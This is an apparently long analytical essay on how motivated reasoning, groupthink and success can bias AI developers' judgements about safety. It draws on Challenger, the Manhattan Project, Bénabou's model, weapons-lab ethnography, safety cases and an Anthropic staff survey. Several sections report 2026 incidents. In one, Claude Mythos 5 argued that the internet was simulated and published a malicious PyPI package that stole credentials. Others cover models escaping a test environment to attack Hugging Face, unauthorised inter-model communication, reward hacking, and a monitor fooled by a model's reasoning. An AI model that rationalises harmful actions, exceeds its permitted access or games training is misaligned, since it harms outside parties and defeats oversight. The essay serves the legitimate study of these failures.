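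Billett and Qian found that the executives bought more of their own company's stock before later deals than before first ones. This suggests they weren't building empires at their shareholders' expense, since it would be odd to buy more stock if they expected the deals to destroy value. Newswise, summarising the research, reported that they probably had no sinister motives. Part of the decline from first deals to later ones could also occur without overconfidence, if executives buy the best targets first.

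An AI company's fast growth has explanations besides its own merits, including huge demand for the technology and investors' eagerness to fund it. Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that much of Anthropic expects to muddle through because it is better at operational excellence than its rivals. This is weak evidence because it is one outsider's paraphrase of private conversations. If the attitude is common, it is hard to reconcile with the events of that summer, when Anthropic discovered that an operational mistake had let its models attack real companies.

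### Reading near misses as safety

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance. Organisations seem to learn from obvious failures, but *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that they find it harder to learn from near misses.

In one experiment, students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission went smoothly. Others read that the flaw caused a problem, but the craft kept transmitting because the sun happened to be in the right place. A third group read that the sun was in the wrong place and the craft was lost. The manager's decisions were the same in all three versions, and people rated the manager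 about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission.

In another experiment, subjects drove a simulated Mars rover. They faced a 95% chance of a severe storm, which they all knew would have a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. One group also read that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen reported in a 2011 Harvard Business Review article, *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, that about three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13% of the others. The earlier escapes had made people more comfortable with the risk without changing their estimate of it.

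Asking developers how likely they think a catastrophe is may not reveal the bias, because a researcher could keep answering 10% for years while worrying less and less about that risk.

Near misses sometimes frighten people into acting. Tinsley and colleagues found that the reaction depends on whether people see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened or as one that did not happen. Most people see it as one that did not happen. According to an article from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings before anything has gone wrong.

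### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to describe how NASA came to accept a fault in the space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in its booster rockets, and the design did not allow for hot gas to damage them. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas eroded one by 0.053 inches. Engineers investigated, found in tests that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches of damage, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights had more erosion, they again analysed it, found a margin of safety and continued flying, and each time erosion became a more ordinary part of flying.

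Vaughan found people following the rules, under pressure to launch, and making decisions that looked reasonable given the previous ones. She had expected to find managers breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule.

In January 1986, the night before the 25th shuttle launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, Thiokol's own managers overruled them, and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission later found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. The engineers had looked mainly at the flights with damage, so they missed how strong the pattern was. The 24 earlier flights looked like a record of success, but they were also the best available evidence that a cold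 launch would be dangerous.

AI developers have also had anomalies. According to a letter from Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026), OpenAI acknowledges in its report on the Hugging Face attack that an internal team noticed its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated the matter. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some flawed training environments (the simulated tasks models practise on), but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings.

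That detail comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also describes the opposite behaviour. In February the company discarded three days of a model's training after seeing signs of reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. An organisation that had come to regard cheating models as normal would not have taken these steps.

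### Escalation of commitment

People sometimes put more resources into a failing course because they chose it. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students played an executive at a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get $10 million for research, while others were told that a predecessor had chosen. The students then read that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Those who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the chosen division got roughly $8 million to $9 million.

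Success raises the stakes for when bad news comes, though it does not itself trigger this effect, since students whose choice paid off did not invest extra money. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made its pause commitment. By May 2026 it was raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, Tech Trenches reports, and a few days later it filed to go public. A founder who then concluded that the company should never have existed would be admitting to a very large mistake.

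If Staw's result applies to AI developers, people who had no part in the decision to start would make better decisions about whether to continue. But newcomers may also find it easier to abandon good promises, as Karnofsky's part in dropping the pause commitment suggests.

### How success changes the race

These biases affect how people read the evidence, but success can also change the facts themselves. When a company makes a lot of money from AI, investors fund its competitors, engineers move into the field, and governments decide they cannot let a rival country get the technology first. These changes make it more likely that someone else would build powerful AI even if that company closed.

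In the invented example from the last section, the risk of catastrophe was 10% if a careful company took part and 15% if others built the technology without it. There was only a 60% chance that others would build it without the company, so staying out carried a risk of 9% and was the better choice. Suppose the company builds anyway, and its success draws in so many competitors that this chance rises to 90%. Dropping out now carries a risk of 13.5%. The extra competitors have probably also raised the 10% risk of taking part, but as long as that risk stays below 13.5%, the company should continue.

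A company's leaders may argue that they should build a technology because it is coming whatever they do. This argument can be wrong when the company opens and later become right because the company opened. The leaders can then make the claim truthfully, but that doesn't prove they were right to start. Critics would also be wrong to assume that a bad decision to start means the company should stop now.

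There are signs that companies respond to each other in this way. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI set an internal model to work on one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics, after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. OpenAI claimed that its model had solved the problem, and people inside the company saw this as a victory in the commercial race.

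In June, three days after confidentially filing to go public, Anthropic announced that it was on a path towards AI that improves itself. Less than a week later, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was aiming to build an automated AI researcher, and the company said the same day that it had also filed to go public. Both companies must have been working towards this for a long time, so neither announcement can have caused the other's project, though the timing of the announcements suggests rivalry. Both announcements also came with calls for some way to slow AI down.

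A careful company's success might also make building AI seem more respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried but says that their building AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". This is plausible, but hardly anyone at Google or in Beijing seems to have needed Anthropic's example to justify building AI. The effect of success on investment is easier to see, and OpenAI bears more responsibility for it than Anthropic, because ChatGPT had set off the rush of investment before Claude was on sale.

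### When the original reason lapses

A project can also outlive the reason for starting it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat described how this happened to the atomic bomb project in his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Rotblat, a Pole working in Britain, had begun research on the bomb in 1939 because he feared Hitler would get one and thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Germany from using it. He joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos early in 1944. He recalled that in March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb programme. He asked to go home, and left on Christmas Eve.

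Rotblat asked his colleagues why they were staying. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. Some agreed with him but were afraid that leaving would damage their careers. Many had joined the work because they feared a German bomb, and they found other reasons to continue when that fear went away.

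A replacement reason can be a good one. A physicist who had never heard of the German programme might have looked at the war with Japan and decided to join. But few people seem to have made that decision afresh. Robert Wilson, who led the research division at Los Alamos, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he could not understand why he had not stopped to reconsider when Germany was defeated. He recalled that leaving was not something people were considering. Rotblat was writing 40 years later and, having left, had his own reasons to remember it as he did, but Wilson, who stayed, supports him on this point.

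OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than Google to develop AI first. By the end of 2022, their company had released the most successful AI product in the world, and it could have asked then whether it still needed to go faster for that reason. Google might have caught up, so the reason had not disappeared as completely as the threat of a German bomb did for the Manhattan Project. But developers now talk less about Google and more about China, and competition with China might not have persuaded OpenAI's founders to start in 2015. A company could guard against this drift by recording why it is building AI and deciding again, from scratch, whenever one of those reasons stops being true.

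### How developers read the 2026 incidents

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Researchers at Anthropic initially took this as proof that their approach was safer, according to Hindustan Times. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records, and within a day it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations.

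In a set of cybersecurity exercises, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left a connection open. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then argued that the internet must be a simulation, partly because the systems' date was in 2026, and published the package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to gain further access.

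In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, Anthropic judged that all this was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It expressed "cautious optimism", partly because the newest of the three models involved had stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real. The letter to Congress that Calvin complained about, which Mowshowitz quotes second-hand, gave much the same explanation.

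The company later withdrew this reading. On 31 August it wrote that the incidents were not only operational issues and named "motivated reasoning" in its own models as one cause. On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

One of its tests is close to ideal for detecting motivated reasoning, though it can't be run on chief executives. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output that the original had received during the attack, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real. The evidence and the model were the same, and the main difference was that the copies were not in the middle of an attack.

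The researchers also re-ran the newest model from earlier points in its attack, and on most runs it kept attacking. Its original decision to stop may therefore have been luck. If so, it was a near miss in Tinsley and colleagues' sense, and Anthropic had counted it in July as a reason for optimism. The July post did warn that three incidents were not a controlled comparison and that more testing was needed, and the company then did that testing. Anthropic's hope that newer models behave better may be right. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models.

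Anthropic's first reading need not have been motivated, although it was the more comfortable one. The July post also ended with four differences between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's, all flattering to Anthropic. But the company had published within a week of starting its search, when it had little evidence besides the models' written reasoning, which was persuasive. Anthropic later found that one of its own automated monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because the monitor accepted the reasoning that nothing was real. Since software with no stake in the company can make this mistake, people can also make it without a motive.

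The letter to Congress is harder to excuse, because its readers were deciding how closely to supervise the company. If staff already doubted the explanation when they sent it, the letter was strategic speech; otherwise it repeated the early error. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, may be able to find out which, because its agreement with Anthropic allows the company's employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators.

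On 2 September Representative Casar wrote that nothing Anthropic had told him suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed for about three months. He also complained that the company had not said whether it could confirm that there were only three. A week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January, that the July search had missed.

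Anthropic clearly revises its beliefs about its models in response to evidence, so those beliefs are not fully insulated. It reversed its diagnosis in six weeks, searched about 481 million more transcripts, and published the details that made its first account look bad.

In the new assessment, Anthropic said the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment, because it had already described milder forms of the same behaviour in reports on earlier models. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's engineers also took comfort in having seen smaller amounts of erosion. But Anthropic said the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be, and cited them as a reason to slow the industry down. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* quotes the company calling them "valuable warning shots", which is how a safety professional would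 want it to see a near miss.

### What success does support

Commercial success is good evidence for part of the case for building. In his reply to Calvin, Dario Amodei wrote that a company trying to raise the industry's standards is far more effective at the frontier, and he gave examples that depend on Anthropic's position. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. In the meantime, it gave selected partners access so they could fix weaknesses in their software. A company with a weaker model could not have given them that head start. Anthropic also helped pass SB 53, California's AI safety law, although it had wanted a stronger version.

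Growth is much weaker evidence that a developer is more careful than its rivals, because careless companies grow too. It does show that a company can take some precautions and still succeed commercially. Amodei says that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons block so many legitimate requests that biologists joke about them and competitors cite them to promote their own products, but the company has still grown very quickly.

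A developer's success counts against the premise that taking part does not speed up the race too much. The qualities that make rivals copy a leading company's safety policies also make them copy its spending and try to beat its release dates. A developer that treats its growth as support for the whole strategy overlooks how that growth also speeds up the race.

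## How groups protect shared beliefs from challenge

A colleague can correct someone who misreads a run of good years, unless the colleague has made the same mistake. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word "groupthink" for this problem in 1972, after studying disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. His list of symptoms, which includes self-censorship and pressure on dissenters, describes groups that have already gone wrong. It does not explain why bad news leads one group to change course and another to defend its beliefs more firmly.

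### Why denial spreads

In *Groupthink*, the Princeton economist Roland Bénabou (2013) used a mathematical model to try to explain the difference. Several people share a project. Each chooses whether to put effort into it, and each person's payoff depends partly on their own work and partly on everyone else's. The project can be in a good state, where the work is valuable, or a bad state, where it is worth less or does damage. Before choosing, everyone receives the same signal about which state they are in.

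In Bénabou's model, group members who receive bad news can accept it and stop, or deny it and carry on. They may deny it by forgetting it, explaining it away or avoiding thinking about it. Denial is tempting because people enjoy looking forward to a good outcome, but it may lead them to work on something harmful. Bénabou gave all members the same news to separate denial from ordinary herding, since nobody then has a reason to copy colleagues who might know more.

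In an example with invented numbers, the project is worth 10 to each member in the good state and −8 in the bad state if everyone works. Other people's work accounts for 80% of each member's payoff, and the good state has an 80% chance before bad news arrives.

If everyone else accepts the news, they stop working. A member who also accepts it expects a payoff of 0, while one who denies it expects 10.

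If everyone else denies the bad news, they keep working. A member who accepts it can stop working but still suffers from what the others do, and so expects 80% of −8, or −6.4. A member who joins in the denial cannot be fully confident that the news was good, because people in this group believe that whatever the news was. That member relies on the original 80% chance of good news and expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−8), or 6.4. Denial now raises the member's expected outcome by 12.8.

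Denial has the same downside in both cases, so someone who would not deny the news for a gain of 10 might deny it for a gain of 12.8. The same people with the same information could then be realists in one company and deniers in another. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

Denial does not spread this way when it is harmless. If the project is still worth 2 in the bad state, a realist among deniers expects 1.6 and a denier expects 8.4. Denial then improves the outlook by only 6.8, because the others' optimism has made the truth easier to bear. Bénabou's examples include team sports and banks that issue plain mortgages, which stay profitable in a mild recession.

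Realism and denial can each sustain themselves, for people who value hope to the right degree, if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

where q is the probability of the good state, θH and θL are the project's values in the good and bad states, and 1 − α is the share of each member's payoff that depends on others. The right-hand side is the loss that other people's denial inflicts on each member in the bad state. Bénabou describes the left-hand side as the basic incentive for denial, which exists whatever the others do. In words, a group can get stuck in denial when the harm its members would do each other by ignoring bad news is large enough compared with that basic incentive. In the first example the two sides are 3.6 and 6.4, so the condition holds. If the bad state were worth −2 instead of −8, they would be 2.4 and 1.6, and the group would have only one stable outcome.

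According to Bénabou, the groups most at risk work with new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but have a small chance of disaster, and their members cannot easily escape the consequences. AI companies fit this description well. An employee who resigns is still exposed to a catastrophe that the rest of the industry causes.

The model fits AI companies less well because the group members it describes deny the bad news, while Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic discuss extinction openly. If they are in denial, it must be about something narrower, such as whether their own company adds to the danger.

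Bénabou also found that denial should spread more easily down a hierarchy than up it, because workers lose their jobs if managers are deluded about the business, while managers lose little if workers are too enthusiastic. If this applies to AI developers, staff should accept bad news later than their leaders. Staff at AI companies signed their letter on pacing AI development in July 2026, two months before Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. This is slight evidence against the prediction, though people may change their minds long before they say so publicly.

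When Bénabou wrote, nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm. He relied partly on evidence from finance. One study found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. The managers were risking their own money, so their optimism about housing was probably sincere. Enron's employees kept an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock, though inertia could also explain this.

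Bénabou also uses the model to explain why groups may want to protect dissenters in advance, through whistle-blower protections and official devil's advocates. Once people have committed to a project, bad news from a colleague only makes them miserable, so they have reason not to listen. They would still have been better off with a rule that forced them to hear it. Without such a rule, they cannot fully trust good news even when it is true, because they would have believed the project was going well either way.

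### Joining, belonging and leaving

A group can also come to share a belief through selection, without anyone denying anything. Bénabou cites work by the economist Eric Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already agree with it. If the same happens in an AI company, the people who leave will probably doubt its strategy more than those who stay, and each departure will leave fewer people to object.

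Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the culture of AI builders, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2026 that young people were taking jobs at AI companies because they feared having no economic future without a stake in one. A friend of hers at Berkeley said about half of her own doctoral cohort had decided to finish early to take such jobs. Sun had also seen independent writers and policy advocates join the companies. These moves leave the outside world with fewer of the people best able to criticise the companies, even if everyone who joins keeps an open mind.

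People have a reason to agree with the groups they belong to. The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term identity-protective cognition for the tendency to judge evidence in ways that keep a person in good standing with their group. He points out that this can serve the individual well, because one voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but the voter can lose friends by disagreeing with their group. The same is roughly true of a junior engineer's opinion of their employer's strategy, but much less true of a chief executive's, which can affect many people.

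The opinions that can hurt a person's standing vary by group. Sun says that among Silicon Valley's investors and start-up founders, "doomer" is an insult for people who want to slow AI down, and that prominent figures on the tech right have tied AI safety to "woke" politics. Safety research has high status inside the leading AI companies, so staff there can probably worry about extinction without losing friends. If they engage in identity-protective cognition, it is more likely to affect how they respond to the claim that their company should close.

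The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people keep their self-respect while doing things their own standards would condemn. They may compare their conduct with something worse, shift responsibility to someone else, or use a bland name for what they are doing. Sun heard similar-sounding reasoning in off-the-record conversations with researchers, many of whom thought that somebody was going to build superintelligence, and that if Anthropic left the race, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on.

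The claim that "they would do it anyway" might be an excuse, but it is also a premise in the case for building AI, and it may be true. People can test whether they are using it as an excuse by asking if they would accept the same reasoning from others. A researcher who thinks it justifies working at Anthropic, but not working at a less careful rival or selling arms to a dictator, needs to explain the difference. There may be a good explanation, since the argument also requires the person to be more careful than whoever would replace them.

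Companies also limit what their staff can say. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the terms after journalists exposed them. Such an agreement makes the company look better to the public, but it also keeps remaining staff from learning why their colleagues left. Keeping research confidential has a similar effect, even when the company has good reasons for it, because outsiders cannot correct work they have not seen.

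The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, whose members do not hear relevant outside views, from echo chambers, whose members hear those views but have learned to distrust the people who hold them. Exposure to outside information can break up a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber whose members expect outsiders to attack them.

Sun describes something like a bubble in San Francisco, where AI researchers look forward to endless leisure on a basic income and do not realise that most Americans want to work. A few opinion polls might correct them. Calling critics "doomers" is more typical of an echo chamber, because it gives people a reason to dismiss an argument before hearing it. Anthropic is not in a bubble about its critics, since Amodei answered Nathan Calvin's complaints in detail. To test whether Anthropic is an echo chamber, someone could show its staff the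 same criticism under a colleague's name and under an outsider's, and compare their reactions.

### Studying a group from inside

Some researchers study how these mechanisms work in practice by spending time among the people concerned. This method, ethnography, is slow and depends a great deal on the observer.

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former anti-nuclear activist, moved to Livermore, California, in 1987 to study the scientists at one of America's two nuclear weapons design laboratories. He spent two and a half years there, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997). MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that three-quarters of the weapons scientists were active Christians and that a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, which counts against the idea that the laboratory simply recruited hawks.

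Gusterson argued in his book *Nuclear Rites* that the laboratory changed people after they arrived. In a passage quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, he writes that secrecy tended to turn the scientists into a privileged, isolated elite and to build loyalty among them. In another passage on the group's site, an administrator who had quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement gives his impression that most employees had taken the job because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never thought much about its morality. If he was right, any moral conviction they had about the work came later, though his own disagreement with the laboratory may have affected his view.

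Debra Rosenthal heard similar things at two other weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia. A young designer complained that nobody outside reviewed his group's work, and that his colleagues mistook the physics of 1955 for the state of the art. Scientists could not list classified projects on a public résumé, so leaving became harder the longer they stayed. AI researchers have secrets too, but they move easily between companies, which probably makes their beliefs more uniform across the industry and less uniform within any one company.

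Gusterson saw the US nuclear weapons laboratories change their position on testing. In the late 1980s the Livermore laboratory insisted that test explosions were the only way to be sure ageing weapons would work. Only Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, disagreed in public. In May 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the US energy secretary, made the directors of the weapons laboratories defend this position against Kidder and two other independent physicists. On the second afternoon, one director said that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they got the same resources as before. America gave up testing, and the laboratories got a replacement programme that began at $4.5 billion a year.

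Gusterson recalls in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that the laboratory built a staff consensus around a complete reversal of position within a decade. The programme paid for lasers and supercomputers that might justify the new view, but the director made his offer before the laboratories had most of them. This looks much like belief following interest, though it could also have been strategic speech by directors who knew they were losing. MIT News reported in 1996 that the test ban had split Livermore by generation, with older scientists still convinced that they had to explode bombs to test them, so some of the change may have come from younger people replacing older ones.

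On a later visit, designers told Gusterson that they trusted the weapons partly because they agreed so closely with one another. Agreement is good evidence when people reach it separately, but much weaker evidence when they trained together and depend on the same programme. The same applies when an AI company's staff agree that its models are safe.

A senior designer told Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced colleague with a simulation program was like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of his own good judgement. His remark fits a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, drew from research on technologies such as missile guidance. MacKenzie suggested that the people who produce technical knowledge are often quite uncertain about it, because they know how they arrived at it. People who rely on the results without having produced them are the most confident,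 and people alienated from the technology are the least confident.

If MacKenzie is right, the people who run safety tests at an AI company should have more doubts than the executives, salespeople and investors who read the summaries. A chief executive could then be sincerely overconfident because doubts were weakened a little at each level of reporting. But MacKenzie offered only a rough diagram, and researchers would need to ask people at each level to find out whether it applies to AI.

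Sun has come closest to doing this for AI, though she has concentrated on researchers. She interviewed them off the record for an hour each about their broad views on AI, and asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all of them, whatever their politics, said they had no idea. Most people she knows in the industry expect AI to displace a great many jobs within a few years. When she asked why they were building it, the most common answer was that the benefits would be enormous, such as an end to disease, while others said it was coming anyway.

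Because people gave those answers in private, the answers make it less likely that developers' public warnings about jobs are only marketing. Sun also thinks that some executives pretend to care about safety to attract researchers who do care about it, so a company's public statements may not reflect what its leaders believe.

Work like Sun's and Gusterson's can show which reasons people give in private, what they find embarrassing to say, and sometimes what changed first. But neither of them drew a random sample, so their work cannot show how common a view is. It also cannot show what the same people would have believed in a different job. Readers cannot check off-the-record remarks, and Sun warns that some of what she hears is an edgy joke. Secrecy also kept Gusterson from watching the scientists at work, so he had to base his book on interviews, according to Danny Reviews' review of *Nuclear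 Rites*.

People who study a group can also change their views of it. Gusterson arrived as a critic of nuclear weapons and came to regard the scientists' work as "important and honorable", according to MIT News. He may have learned something other activists did not know, or he may have grown fond of the people he was studying, and the mechanisms he described may have influenced him too.

### Safety cases

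Off-the-record interviews reveal beliefs that companies do not publish. In a safety case, a developer has to explain why it believes a system is safe, so that others can examine that belief. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the argument must cover the setting where people will use the system, and readers should assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise. Six industries in the UK use the method, according to *Safety Cases* (2024).

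Barrett and colleagues, who want outside challengers for every safety case, write that constructing one "is an example of motivated reasoning". The team sets out to show that the system is safe rather than to find out whether it is. It might, for instance, test a model's hacking ability on tasks unlikely to reveal it. Calling this motivated reasoning stretches the term slightly, because people can argue for a conclusion without believing it, as a lawyer can for a client. But people who spend months building an argument for their employer's product may well come to believe it more than they should.

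Slight overconfidence in each part of an argument can add up to serious overconfidence in the whole. Barrett and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of a safety case in which every part had to be right. To be 95% confident in the whole, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each part. If the true figure for each part were 97%, a difference few people can detect by introspection, confidence in the whole should be only about 81%.

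Their remedy is to divide the work. The developer's team makes the strongest case it can and looks for weaknesses in it. Colleagues who did not help write the case then challenge it, followed by outside reviewers. The team revises the case after each stage and records any doubts it cannot resolve. Barrett and colleagues report that outsiders reviewing a missile defence system found that it might launch by accident. Someone involved thought the reviewers noticed this partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

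They compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence roughly cancel out. But a trial also has a judge, and rules that require each side to share evidence. With an AI safety case, the developer holds nearly all the evidence and usually makes the final decision. Opposing biases are therefore unlikely to cancel out unless outsiders have good access and someone other than the developer can act on what they find.

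Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed Google DeepMind's published case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. DeepMind argued that a model could do this only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. Tests suggested that Gemini fell short.

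Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' confirmation bias. They found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether it had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They thought the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

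The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth, citing two accidents in which nobody needed to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but the Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so they were somewhat lenient with their own evidence.

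These gaps do not show that DeepMind's researchers reasoned towards the answer they wanted. Honest authors in a hurry leave gaps too, and the reviewers said the problems reflected the state of the field. The reviewers were also looking only for flaws that made the system seem less safe, so finding such flaws is weak evidence about the researchers' motives. DeepMind's researchers had listed several weaknesses in their own argument, as one would hope from people who wanted an accurate answer.

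The exercise provides limited evidence about outside review in general, for two reasons. Stephen Barrett worked on both the 2025 proposal and the 2026 review, so he had some interest in finding that review was worthwhile. The reviewers also had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They spent much of their effort reconstructing information the company might already have had.

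They also recommend that reviewers assess the risks and identify the weakest parts of the argument before they read the developer's own assessment. This change would cost almost nothing. It is easier to avoid settling on a conclusion than to be talked out of one, which fits Philip Tetlock's finding that warning people to expect scrutiny reduced bias only when the warning came before they saw the evidence.

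The reviewers worried that criticising a published safety case might discourage developers from publishing more. DeepMind released its argument voluntarily and received a long list of faults, criticism it would have avoided by releasing nothing. Bénabou's reasoning about dissent suggests a solution. A developer could commit to outside review before it knows what the reviewers will find, or the law could require every developer to do so. The timing matters because, once there is bad news, the people who most need to hear it will have the strongest reasons to keep the reviewers out.

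## Comparing the beliefs of insiders and outsiders

Surveys can cover thousands of people, whereas interviews and reviews of safety cases examine a few closely. Researchers ask people with and without a stake in the answer the same questions, then work out what besides the stake could explain any difference between the groups.

The size of a gap between insiders' and outsiders' beliefs is not enough to establish that motivated reasoning caused it, because better information, selection and strategic speech can also produce one.

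### Anthropic's survey of its staff

The most direct comparison for AI comes from Anthropic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI that way.

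Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while American workers expected 28%. More than half of staff thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their work, compared with 5% of American workers.

Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can do now. About a quarter of each group thought it could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff expected it to manage this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid argues that privileged access cannot explain the gap, because access should also have made the groups disagree about the present.

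That argument is weak. Insiders may have learned how fast the models improve, since someone who has worked with several generations of them knows more about the trend than someone who has used only the latest. Two groups can also reach the same average for different reasons, one from testing the models and the other from reading headlines. The groups also disagreed on one question about present AI. Among people who use it at work, 59% of Anthropic staff but only 26% of the public said that it cut the time needed for a suitable task to a quarter or less.

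The breakdown by AI use roughly indicates how much experience matters. Among Americans who had never used AI, 28% expected it to master at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 56% of Americans who used it regularly at work and 96% of Anthropic staff. Regular use is therefore associated with 28 points of the 68-point gap between Americans who had never used AI and Anthropic staff, or about two-fifths. The association is weaker on the question about people's own work. Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33% of their work, while the regular users among them expected 40% and Anthropic staff expected 75%.

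These figures could overstate the effect of experience, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to use it. They could also understate it, because regular users outside the company have much less experience than its employees. ITHome, a Chinese technology site relaying a Business Insider report, notes that Anthropic staff have bigger budgets for AI tools and often try models before their release. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, estimates that a 36-hour research run inside a laboratory uses 31 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). A customer who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would use about 3 million in the same time. Hardly anyone has an insider's experience without also having an insider's stake, so no breakdown of the public can fully separate the effects of the two.

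Staff may be more optimistic about growth partly because of who applies to work at AI companies. Sacher and colleagues fed each person's survey answers into an economic model to estimate how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 if that person were right. The median was 5.4% for the public, 17.1% for staff, and 12.5% for 23,075 people who took a shorter version of the survey on Anthropic's website. The website group's median was therefore about 60% of the way from the public's to the staff's, though presumably most of the group had never worked for Anthropic. These respondents came from 146 countries and chose to take part, so their answers can't be generalized to a wider population. They do show that people interested enough to visit an AI company's website can share much of insiders' optimism about growth, and such people are the most likely to apply for a job there.

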